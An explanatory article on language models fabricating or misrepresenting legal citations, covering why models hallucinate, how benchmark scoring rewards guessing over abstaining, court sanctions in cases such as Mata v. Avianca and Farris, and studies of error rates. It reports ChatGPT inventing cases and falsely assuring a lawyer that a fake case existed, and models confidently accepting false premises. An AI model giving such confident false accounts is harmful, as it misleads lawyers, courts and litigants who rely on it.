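# Fabricated citations and subtle legal errors in language model output, and who can detect them

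## What makes a legal citation count, and why language models get citations wrong

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer legal questions in the style of a trained lawyer, with citations. Some of those answers contain errors that are hard to notice from the writing alone. Such an error is usually called a hallucination, which means a legal answer that states something false or claims support from a source that does not provide it. The best-known kind is the fabricated citation, a reference to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist. A subtler kind is a citation to a real case for something the case does not say. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) recounts that since late 2022 courts have penalised lawyers, and people representing themselves, for filing papers that contain either kind. Readers need some knowledge of what a citation is for to tell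 the two apart, and of how the models work to understand why they occur.

### The parts of a citation

American lawyers identify a court decision by its place in print. A library guide from Salisbury University labels the parts of this example:

*Am. Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc.*, 60 F.3d 913, 915 (2d Cir. 1994)

The names identify the parties. "F.3d" stands for the third series of the Federal Reporter. A reporter is a set of volumes that prints courts' decisions. The decision begins on page 913 of volume 60. The next number, 915, is the pincite, which gives the exact page where the cited point is supposed to appear. The parentheses contain the court, here the federal Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, and the year.

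Writers omit the court from a citation when the reporter already identifies it. Northeastern University's law library gives the example of the Massachusetts Reports, which print only decisions of that state's highest court, whereas a volume of the Federal Supplement could hold a decision from a federal trial court anywhere in the country. Many cases appear in two or three reporters and so have "parallel" citations. Any one of these is enough to find the case, according to the University of Houston-Downtown's library.

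A legal citation has a rigid format but no check digit, so changing 913 to 931 leaves it looking just as valid. A reader can find the error only by opening volume 60 or a database that holds its contents.

### Holding, binding authority and good law

A court's opinion can run to dozens of pages, but the part that counts as law is the holding, which is what the court decided on the legal question before it. LawProse's *Acknowledging dictum*, a short lesson for legal writers, defines the holding as an appellate court's determination of a matter of law "pivotal to its decision" and calls everything else in the opinion dictum. In *Texaco*, the Second Circuit held that the company's photocopying of journal articles for one of its scientists was not fair use under copyright law. The opinion also sets out Texaco's arguments that the copying was fair use. A sentence quoted from that passage would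 be a accurate quotation from a real case, but it would state a position the court rejected.

Lawyers do not fully agree on where a holding ends. Under the traditional test, dictum is anything the decision did not need. A 1952 *Stanford Law Review* article, quoted in UNC School of Government's *Articles related to dicta*, ridiculed this test on the ground that, strictly speaking, an appellate decision needs only the court's order. Some disputes over whether an answer misstates a holding will therefore have no clear resolution, though presenting a losing argument as the holding is wrong under any test.

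A court does not have to follow every genuine holding. Wayne, Painter and Mayer (2025) explain the rules in *Which Court Is Binding?*, a handout from Georgetown's law school. Federal trial courts, called district courts, sit below regional courts of appeals, and the Supreme Court sits above them all. A court must follow the decisions of the higher courts that cover its location, which are called binding authority. A federal trial judge in Manhattan, which is in the Second Circuit, must therefore follow *Texaco*. For a federal judge in North Carolina, which is in the Fourth Circuit, *Texaco* is only persuasive, meaning she may choose whether to adopt its reasoning. A district court's decision binds no other court. State courts form separate systems, and rulings from the lower federal courts do not bind them. Court names can also mislead, since the Court of Appeals is an intermediate court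 in Virginia but the highest court in New York.

A legal authority can also stop being good law, if someone with the power to do so overrules, reverses, repeals or replaces it. In *Baker v. Nelson*, 409 U.S. 810 (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed an appeal from Minnesota in a single sentence, on the ground that same-sex marriage raised no substantial federal question. In *Obergefell v. Hodges*, 576 U.S. 644 (2015), the Court held by five votes to four that same-sex couples have a right to marry, and expressly overruled *Baker*, according to Schlager Group's *Obergefell v. Hodges*. A citation to *Baker* today has the right names, volume and page and refers to a decision of the country's highest court, but it supports no legal argument because the case is no longer good law. The text of *Baker* doesn't show that it was overruled, so lawyers check a citator, a database service that shows how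 later courts have treated a case.

### Why a model writes a citation to nothing

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model as a function from text to text. The model builds its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers fit that distribution to an enormous body of writing. On its own, the model does not look anything up. If it is given a case name followed by "60 F.3d", the most likely continuation is a page number, so the model produces one whether or not the training text established the correct one. A "temperature" setting controls how much randomness goes into the draw. Dahl and colleagues ran most of their tests at temperature zero, where the model always returns its most likely response, and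 still found frequent hallucinations.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example similar to a fabricated legal citation. When asked for the title of OpenAI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation, a widely used chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong.

Kalai is the lead author of the most developed account of why this happens. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who guess on a hard exam. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is a fuller version, published in *Nature*. Their argument covers pretraining and then the tests developers use to judge their models.

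For pretraining, they tie the writing of true statements to an easier task, that of sorting true statements from false. Take a pile that is half valid statements and half errors, and use the model as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

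where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that cut-off, that is, how far the total probability it puts on statements above the line departs from their true share. Pretraining tends to make δ small. The ratio |V|/|E| is small whenever a question has few right answers and many wrong ones, as with a birthday (364 wrong dates) or, one would think, the volume and page of a case. What remains is the sorting error. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn, so it sorts them well. A birthday follows no pattern, and a model that has not met it cannot tell the right date from the others. In a stylised setting, Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data: if 20% of birthdays appear once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of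 birthdays wrong, even when every training document is accurate.

A legal citation combines both sorts of material. Its form is regular, like spelling, but its numbers are arbitrary, like birthdays, which would explain why false citations look convincing. Kalai and colleagues are more cautious about applying this explanation to references. Published work tends to be mentioned in many places, so few references should appear only once in the training data, yet invented references have been a prominent problem. They suggest that poor representation may be to blame, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same text. Their discussion concerns books and articles. In case law, famous decisions are cited repeatedly while many trial-court rulings are cited once or never, so rarity and poor representation probably both contribute, though the theory does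 not specify how much each does.

The bound also applies only to a model that has just finished pretraining. Later training can and does reduce hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues point to scoring to explain why so much remains. Most of the influential benchmarks they reviewed give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. If a model has a 60% chance of having the right case, guessing scores 0.6 points on average and abstaining scores zero. If a wrong answer lost three points, the same guess would average 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6, and the model should guess only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

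They tested this on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. The procedure reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61 on accuracy, though with one point deducted for each error, its score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safer version. They propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself, so that a model can guess when errors are harmless and abstain otherwise.

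Demir applied the idea to legal authority. He took 5,314 passages from court opinions, each citing a case whose holding had been blanked out, and asked models to pick the holding from a list. In 1,670 of them, he replaced the true holding with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the correct answer. Six text-generating models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. These percentages are weak evidence about the best systems, because most of the models were cheap ones on low reasoning settings and picking from a list differs from writing a brief. But they show that explicitly letting models abstain often doesn't stop them from choosing a wrong holding.

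*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which introduces a questionnaire on how reliable models seem to their users, presents another explanation alongside Kalai's, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. If the proof is right, hallucination cannot be eliminated entirely, but that does not make any particular rate of false citations unavoidable. The paper also cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty.

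### Looking the law up first

The obvious remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, which lets the model use outside sources. A search system selects documents that seem relevant to the question, and the language model writes its answer from the question and those documents. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the year *Brown v. Board of Education* was decided. A model working from memory may produce a realistic but wrong year for an obscure case. With retrieval, the system finds the case in a database and gives the model the date.

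Giving the model search access to a database of real cases works well against invented citations, because the links lead to cases that exist. It works less well against other errors, and the commercial tools that Magesh and colleagues tested still hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries. Search systems mostly match wording, but a legal document's relevance also depends on which court wrote it and when. Some questions have no document that answers them. The model can also misread the documents it retrieves, since judges write for readers who already know the background.

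In one of their examples, LexisNexis's tool answered a question about abortion law incorrectly but linked to a real case that no court had overturned, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. *Reynolds* describes the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The tool gave that test as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. A reader who clicked the link would have found a real opinion that seemed to confirm the answer.

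### Correct answers and grounded answers

Magesh and colleagues classify such cases by correctness, which concerns the law, and groundedness, which concerns the sources. A response is correct if it is factually accurate and relevant, and incorrect if it contains any inaccurate information. They assess groundedness only for correct responses. They illustrate these criteria with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

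| Response | Correctness | Groundedness | Overall label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona* | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucination |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| There is no such right | Incorrect | Not assessed | Hallucination |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Not assessed | Incomplete |

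A misgrounded answer states the law correctly but cites a real source that does not support the statement or does not apply. An answer would be misgrounded, for example, if it correctly stated an unrelated rule and cited *Miranda*, the case about warnings before police questioning. A source from the wrong jurisdiction also makes an answer misgrounded, even if the model reports it faithfully. This is stricter than usage in computer science, where "grounded" means only that the output sticks to the documents supplied. Misrepresented authority is a broader category that covers any citation of a real source for something it does not say, whether or not the statement is true.

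Vendors have used narrower definitions. Magesh and colleagues note that one Thomson Reuters executive seemed to reserve "hallucination" for invented authorities. By that standard, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would never hallucinate, because the case exists, even if it had nothing to do with the question.

Whether a legal answer is correct also depends on when it is given. "There is no such right" would have been a defensible answer in much of the country before 2015, and the first row of the table is correct only while *Obergefell* is good law. It was still good law in June 2026, when The Advocate's *Marriage equality turns 11 as conservatives renew their attacks* (2026) reported that a bid to overturn it had failed.

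### From raters' choices to a trained model

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on human judgments. Preference raters are paid to compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developers then train a reward model, a separate program that scores answers, to give the chosen answers higher scores than the rejected ones. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A variant called direct preference optimization trains on the raters' choices without a separate reward model. The effect of this kind of training on hallucination is disputed. Kalai and colleagues list it among the methods that reduce hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) counts it among the causes, because raters often prefer a confident,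 fluent answer to a hedged one and the reward model learns to score answers the same way. Both can be true, depending on whether raters recognise the errors in the answers they compare.

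## How courts have dealt with fabricated citations

Court files contain detailed records of people, many of them lawyers, accepting a language model's legal errors as true. *Mata v. Avianca*, a small injury claim against an airline, made the problem famous. In a June 2023 opinion, P. Kevin Castel, the federal judge in the case, reconstructed what happened almost day by day.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

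Roberto Mata sued Avianca in February 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit as too late because the Montreal Convention, an international treaty, gives passengers two years to sue. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year limit, and needed cases to support the argument.

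Steven Schwartz, a lawyer with about thirty years' experience, did the research. His firm's database gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he believed was a "super search engine". He first told it to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, and it produced an argument that cited no cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, which, according to Castel, ChatGPT made up.

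Schwartz was not licensed to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the paper under penalty of perjury and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had checked its flow and grammar but had not read any of the cases it cited.

Avianca's lawyers replied two weeks later that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they could find did not support Mata's argument. They named seven missing decisions. LoDuca passed this reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither withdrew anything. Castel then searched for the cases himself, could not find several of them, and ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine.

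LoDuca asked for more time, saying he was on vacation, but Schwartz was the one away. On 25 April LoDuca filed copies or excerpts of eight decisions, in an affidavit that Schwartz had written and LoDuca had signed without asking any questions. ChatGPT had invented six of the decisions. The citation for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, is correctly formatted: 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). Its text begins with Susan Varghese suing over a man's death, then switches to Anish Varghese, whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". Page 1339 of that volume belongs to a different case from a different court, and the Eleventh Circuit's clerk confirmed that the decision was not genuine. *Varghese* also cites other cases, some invented and some real. One of the real cases, *In re Rimstat*, concerns sanctions for lawyers' misconduct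 and does not discuss the bankruptcy question.

Schwartz had plenty of warning, since he had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it. At some point he also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it answered that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases. He didn't admit where the cases came from until 25 May, three weeks after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why the court should not punish him. Castel did not believe Schwartz's testimony at the hearing that he had thought "F.3d" meant "federal district, third department".

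The main legal basis for the penalty was Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, anyone who signs a court paper, or defends it later, certifies after reasonable inquiry that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. An invented opinion is not existing law, but Castel needed more than that to impose a sanction, a court's penalty for misconduct in a case. If Avianca had asked for sanctions, the lawyers would have had 21 days to withdraw the paper, and if they hadn't, unreasonable conduct would have been enough. Because Castel raised the matter himself, the Second Circuit's case law required him to find bad faith. He found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by signing without any inquiry and by lying about the vacation. He found that Schwartz had done so by not disclosing his failed search for *Varghese* and by claiming that ChatGPT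 had merely supplemented his research, when it had supplied every substantive argument.

Judge Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them and to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He did not order an apology because he thought a forced one would be insincere. He wrote that the record would "look quite different" if the lawyers had told the truth soon after Avianca's reply. The firm insisted that it had made a good-faith mistake, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. Mata lost his suit because he had filed it too late.

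### Penalties since 2023

A $5,000 penalty is not small by later standards. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal papers. Of its 50 newest entries in early May 2026, 18 concerned lawyers. Nine of those list a sum of money, from $1,000 to $17,200, with a median of $2,500. Another 28 concerned people who represented themselves. The database lists no fine for any of them, and most received a warning.

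The largest penalties have grown a great deal. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, an out-of-state lawyer filed more than 20 fake citations and quotations. The court dismissed the case and fined him $15,500, according to Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026). By the end of March 2026 it had added $94,704.38 in costs and fees, and ordered the local lawyer on the case to pay 15% of that, about $14,200. The court also sanctioned the client, according to *Parade of Horribles* (2026) on NWSidebar, the Washington State Bar's blog. The case is a poor guide to what other lawyers can expect, since Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke called it "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume" (quoted in the ABA Journal).

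The local lawyer had argued that he did not help write the briefs and did not know the court's rules required him to review them, according to Oregon Catalyst's *More AI Hallucinations in an Oregon Court*. In November 2026, a Delaware magistrate judge was more lenient with a lawyer in a similar position. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that all three lawyers on a brief had broken professional rules, but only two received $3,000 sanctions. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

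Oregon's Court of Appeals has set fines of $500 to $1,000 for each hallucinated citation. In March 2026 it fined a lawyer $10,000 for 15 invented cases, according to the ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases breaks down how errors*. The fine could have been $16,500, but the presiding judge considered the lawyer's serious health problems.

Courts have also begun to restrict where lawyers may practise. In *LNU v. Blanche*, an order of 3 June 2026, the Ninth Circuit sanctioned two immigration lawyers, Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds, whose briefs contained nonexistent cases, misattributed quotations and gross misrepresentations of real cases. The court fined each of them $2,500, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and required them to disclose any use of AI for two years, according to the ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over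 AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*. The lawyers blamed their brief writers, who they thought had probably used AI without permission. The writers had no law licences, and the lawyers admitted that they did not vet the writers' citations. *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations* (Varona, 2026) reports that the judges called this an "extraordinary confession". The judges also found that both men had "knowingly or recklessly made false statements" at every later step.

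Five days later a federal judge in Mississippi, Sharion Aycock, removed all four lawyers from a fee dispute in which both sides had filed invented citations. She barred the two out-of-state lawyers from her district for two years, according to the law firm Steptoe.

Lawyers caught citing fabricated cases have often made things worse by how they responded. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for filing an AI-drafted brief without checking it and for not being forthcoming when the judges asked about it. When the Sixth Circuit made a similar request in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, two lawyers called the order "void on its face" and accused the court of harassment. The court sanctioned them under its inherent authority and an appellate rule against frivolous appeals. According to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, an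 Alabama lawyer who had cited a made-up precedent promised not to do it again, then cited nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence.

Stephen Aarons, a lawyer in New Mexico, was appealing his client's murder conviction and life sentence. He gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". His brief then described testimony from witnesses who did not exist. The state's Supreme Court held him in contempt in September 2026, fined him $5,000 and said it would refer him for disciplinary investigation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Looking up every case cited in such a brief would not expose the false statements, because they concern the trial record. Aarons said he had not understood how much AI could hallucinate, but the justices found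 that hard to believe after three years of headlines. A public defender has since taken over the appeal.

The Supreme Court of Ohio went further on 24 November 2026, when it indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer, Arleesha Wilson. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes a sequence much like Schwartz's. Wilson cited four nonexistent cases in a suit against the city of Cleveland, and the city pointed them out about two weeks later. When the federal court told her to produce the cases, she filed 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a hearing she offered three other cases from different years or courts, or with slightly different names, and she did not admit using AI until the judge asked. The federal court fined her $7,500 and found that she had misrepresented seven other cases in the brief. But the suspension rested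 on five client matters, including a dispute over a roof in which her clients later won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. The Ohio court might well have been more lenient if the four fake cases had been her only offence.

State bars are also bringing cases. In California, two lawyers face disciplinary charges over nonexistent or irrelevant citations, and a third has accepted terms that include a short suspension, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *AI Hallucinations Put Three California Lawyers In State Bar Crosshairs* (2026).

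### Real cases, false quotations

The invented cases in *Mata* were fairly easy to expose because nobody could find them. *United States v. Farris*, which the Sixth Circuit decided on 3 April 2026, involved citations to real authorities.

John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug offences and was appealing an increase in his sentence for having led others. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had practised for 40 years without being disciplined. A member of Howe's staff uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, which produced a first draft of the brief. Howe worked on it for six hours and filed it. The judges became suspicious when they saw the file's name, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

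They then found that three quotations were not in the cited sources, which were the commentary to the federal sentencing guidelines and two of the Sixth Circuit's own decisions. The brief also misstated what both decisions held. It cited *United States v. Washington* as reversing a similar increase, but the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony* the court did set an increase aside, but over a counting method that had nothing to do with Farris. The brief quoted *Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone, although the defendant had conceded that he had.

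The court gave Howe credit for promptly admitting all this, but it still removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal, and sent its opinion to the Kentucky bar and its own chief judge to consider discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs. The judges wrote that citing real authorities "does not absolve him", and cited Magesh and colleagues' study to warn lawyers that tools from trusted companies also make mistakes.

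Such tools may not rule out invented cases either. Charlotin's entries for April 2026 include one filing with a fabricated case attributed to CoCounsel, and two with three and seven fabricated cases attributed to LexisNexis tools. These attributions are not conclusive, because lawyers sometimes use several tools on one brief. The Fifth Circuit has also noticed errors like Howe's. It wrote in February 2026 that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

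### How many cases there are

Charlotin's database held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The latest count, from 23 November 2026, is 2,334, according to Robert's interview *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

| Date | Cases in the database | Reported by |
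|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| Late January 2026 | 979 | Charlotin |
| Early May 2026 | 1,398 | Charlotin |
| October 2026 | 2,203 | Demir |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

Of the 2,203 matters Demir counted, 933 (42%) involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. Many filings contain both this error and invented cases.

The list has grown faster than the problem, because Charlotin adds older decisions when he learns of them. Of the 2,203 matters, 1,264 dated from 2026, which leaves 939 from earlier years. The database had listed only 712 at the end of December 2025, so roughly 227 of the older decisions, nearly a quarter, were added after that date.

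Late additions also make the recent decline in cases less certain. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. But the third-quarter count would need to rise by only 16% to match the second quarter's current total. The fourth-quarter drop is much steeper, even allowing for the remaining weeks, but that quarter also has the most decisions left to find. Decisions can also come months after the filings they concern, as with Wilson, who filed her brief in the spring of 2025 and was fined in October. A fall in decisions may therefore reflect what lawyers were doing half a year earlier.

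Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". That is fair for the cases he can see, but with some exceptions, he includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. The database therefore misses fake citations that nobody noticed, that a lawyer quietly withdrew, or that a judge ignored. His coverage is strongest for the United States, where court information is easier to get. One of his entries, the Kansas case *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, suggests what courts overlook. The court did not establish whether the plaintiff's brief contained any hallucinations, but Charlotin ran it through an automated checker he had built, which flagged at least two hallucinations and several misrepresentations.

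### Who files them

Most of these filings come from people without lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn downloaded Charlotin's US cases in October 2025 and excluded 160 that involved pro se litigants. In the remaining 114, a lawyer's filing contained errors that the court or the other side blamed on AI or suspected it had caused. She then looked up those lawyers' firms.

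Half of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices, and another 40% had between two and 25 lawyers. Only two had more than a thousand. The lawyer represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. The AI tool was identified in just 34 cases. ChatGPT was used in 18 of them, Westlaw's tools in six and LexisNexis's in three. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and one of them appeared in four cases within 30 days.

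Pfefferkorn's sample is not enough to show that small firms are careless. She had no figures for how many papers each kind of firm files, and she describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices. A large firm may also have more people to catch an error before it reaches a court. Her explanation is that lawyers in small practices have heavy caseloads and little support, so the tools look like a godsend to them. Her sample also includes two very large firms, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, which those reasons don't excuse.

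### Who caught the errors

In *Mata* and in Wilson's case, the opposing lawyers found the fake citations within about two weeks, while in *Farris* the judges found them. Currier (2026), in *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*, quotes an ABA Journal report that courts have admonished lawyers for failing to identify and report fake citations in the other side's papers. But opponents are not a reliable safeguard, and in the Mississippi fee dispute both sides filed fake citations.

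Fabricated citations have also appeared in decisions by judges and arbitrators. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order in *Payne v. State* and suspended the lawyer responsible from appearing before it for six months. Charlotin lists the case under both "prosecutor" and "judge", with two fabricated and two misrepresented citations. In Canada, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

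All these people had legal training or held positions that normally require it, but it helped them little because they did not use it. LoDuca did not open the cases. Sethi and Rounds left the citations to their writers. Howe spent six hours on his draft but, by his own account, did not adequately verify it. Schwartz did at least search for the *Varghese* citation, which takes no legal education, but he explained away the result. He told the court he thought the case might be unpublished or hard to get.

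The errors in *Farris* take more skill to find than a made-up quotation, which anyone can catch by searching the opinion. To see that *Anthony* did not help Farris, a reader has to understand why the court set the increase aside. Court records don't show how reliably a careful lawyer would notice that, because briefs corrected before filing never enter the database.

### Rules on verification

Rule 11 already requires both lawyers and pro se litigants to make a reasonable inquiry. Some states want to specify what that means for citations. Florida has amended its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited". As of June 2026, the decision, No. SC2026-0673, was awaiting publication in the state's reporter, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

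California requires its courts to adopt policies on their own use of generative AI that address hallucinated output. Its rule for lawyers was still a State Bar proposal when Demir described it in autumn 2026. The proposal would amend the professional rule on honesty towards courts to require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Texas also had only a proposal, under which anyone who signs a filing would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

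A brief like Howe's cites real authorities, so under Florida's rule much would depend on whether "accurately cited" covers the holding or just the reference. Texas would explicitly cover holdings and quotations, though a lawyer might argue that misreading a holding is not fabricating it. California's proposal applies only to lawyers, but most of the people filing these papers do not have a lawyer.

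Signed promises have a poor record. LoDuca signed under penalty of perjury. Pfefferkorn expects that even if every court demanded a declaration about AI's fallibility, some lawyers would sign it and then file an unchecked brief anyway. Some judges have instead asked for copies of the cited authorities. In January 2026, according to Charlotin, a federal court in Montana ordered a pro se litigant to file hard copies of every authority he cited. But copies can also be fabricated, and Schwartz answered Castel's demand for them with text from ChatGPT. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit addressed this problem by requiring copies from Westlaw or LexisNexis, which someone then had to compare with the brief.

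## Measuring how often chatbots get the law wrong

Court records show which errors chatbots make but not how often they make them, because courts rarely hear about the correct answers. Researchers measure error rates by asking the models legal questions and checking the answers. Published rates range from zero to nearly 90%. Some of that variation reflects progress between 2023 and 2026, and much of the rest reflects choices about what to ask, what to count as an error and where to look up the answers.

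### Questions about random federal cases

The best-known figures come from Dahl and colleagues, who tested four models from 2023: Google's PaLM 2, Meta's Llama 2, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which then ran ChatGPT. They drew 5,000 cases at random from each level of the federal courts and wrote 14 types of question about them. The simplest was whether a case was real. Others covered who wrote the opinion, whether the court affirmed or reversed the lower court's decision, and what the case held.

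Databases already held the answers for nine of the question types. A response that differed from the database counted as a hallucination, but a refusal to answer did not. On these questions, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 hallucinated 88% of the time.

No database lists the holding of every case, so Dahl and colleagues checked whether a model's answers contradicted each other. They took 100 cases from each level of court and asked twice about the holding and four other complex matters, at a temperature that let the answers vary. They then used GPT-4 to compare the two answers. GPT-4's own answers about the holding conflicted in 60% of Supreme Court cases and 83% of appeals court cases.

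Dahl and colleagues treat these figures as minimum error rates, since a model that repeats the same mistake doesn't contradict itself. GPT-4's measured error rate was only 8% on questions about what happened after a Supreme Court decision, because it tended to repeat that the case had ended there, when many cases go back to a lower court. But a contradiction proves only that at least one of two answers is wrong, so the guaranteed minimum error rate for a single answer about a holding is half as high, about 30% for the Supreme Court and 42% for the appeals courts.

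Refusals can also greatly change a measured hallucination rate. GPT-4 hallucinated 0.1% of the time when the prompt simply asked for a quotation from an appeals court opinion, but 64% of the time when the prompt included a few worked examples. It could hardly have quoted 99.9% of randomly chosen opinions correctly, so it presumably declined most of the requests without examples, although Dahl and colleagues describe refusals as rare overall.

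The models scored highest when asked whether a case was real, but every case in that test was real, and the models tended to answer yes to anything. ChatGPT also said yes when Schwartz asked it whether *Varghese*, a fabricated case, was real.

The 58% figure for GPT-4 averages over types of question that nobody asks in those proportions, and over cases that few people ask about, so it doesn't measure how likely GPT-4 was to answer a lawyer's question wrongly. Error rates were much lower for roughly the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases, and higher for cases in the lower courts. GPT-4 named the wrong court for 49% of appeals court cases and 83% of district court cases. It made no such mistakes for Supreme Court cases, whose citations identify the court because its decisions have their own reporter. People with ordinary disputes mostly appear in trial courts, where the models were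 least accurate.

Dahl and colleagues also asked the models for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled a case that it had never overruled. GPT-4 supplied a year 53% of the time, GPT-3.5 82% and PaLM 2 every time. When asked about a dissent by a judge who had not dissented, GPT-4 accepted the false premise in 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals court cases. Llama 2 almost never accepted a false premise, but often because it wrongly answered that the case or judge did not exist. People without legal training are probably more likely to ask questions like these, since they may not know that the premise is wrong.

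The models' confidence was a poor guide to their errors. Dahl and colleagues measured confidence by sampling ten more answers to each question and counting how many agreed with the model's main answer. All four models were overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 6 percentage points for PaLM 2, 10 for GPT-3.5, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2. GPT-4 was right more often than the others, but when it was wrong it was more likely to mislead than GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2.

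### Citations in drafted documents

The lawyers in *Mata* and *Farris* got into trouble over documents that a model had drafted, and drafting is a different task from answering quiz questions. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested drafting directly. They collected court filings that contained AI hallucinations and worked backwards to prompts that could have produced them. One prompt describes a plaintiff who cannot afford the court's filing fee and asks for an objection, with relevant cases, to a judge's recommendation against waiving the fee.

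Liu and colleagues gave 92 such prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each had been the default for free ChatGPT users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed, or if the volume and page belonged to a case with a different name. For example, a citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, failed because *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* is at that page.

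About 25% of the GPT-3.5 models' citations failed. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 release of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001). Demir cites this increase as evidence that the problem is not fading with newer models. It does show that progress can reverse, but GPT-5.1's failure rate was still far lower than that of the GPT-3.5 models.

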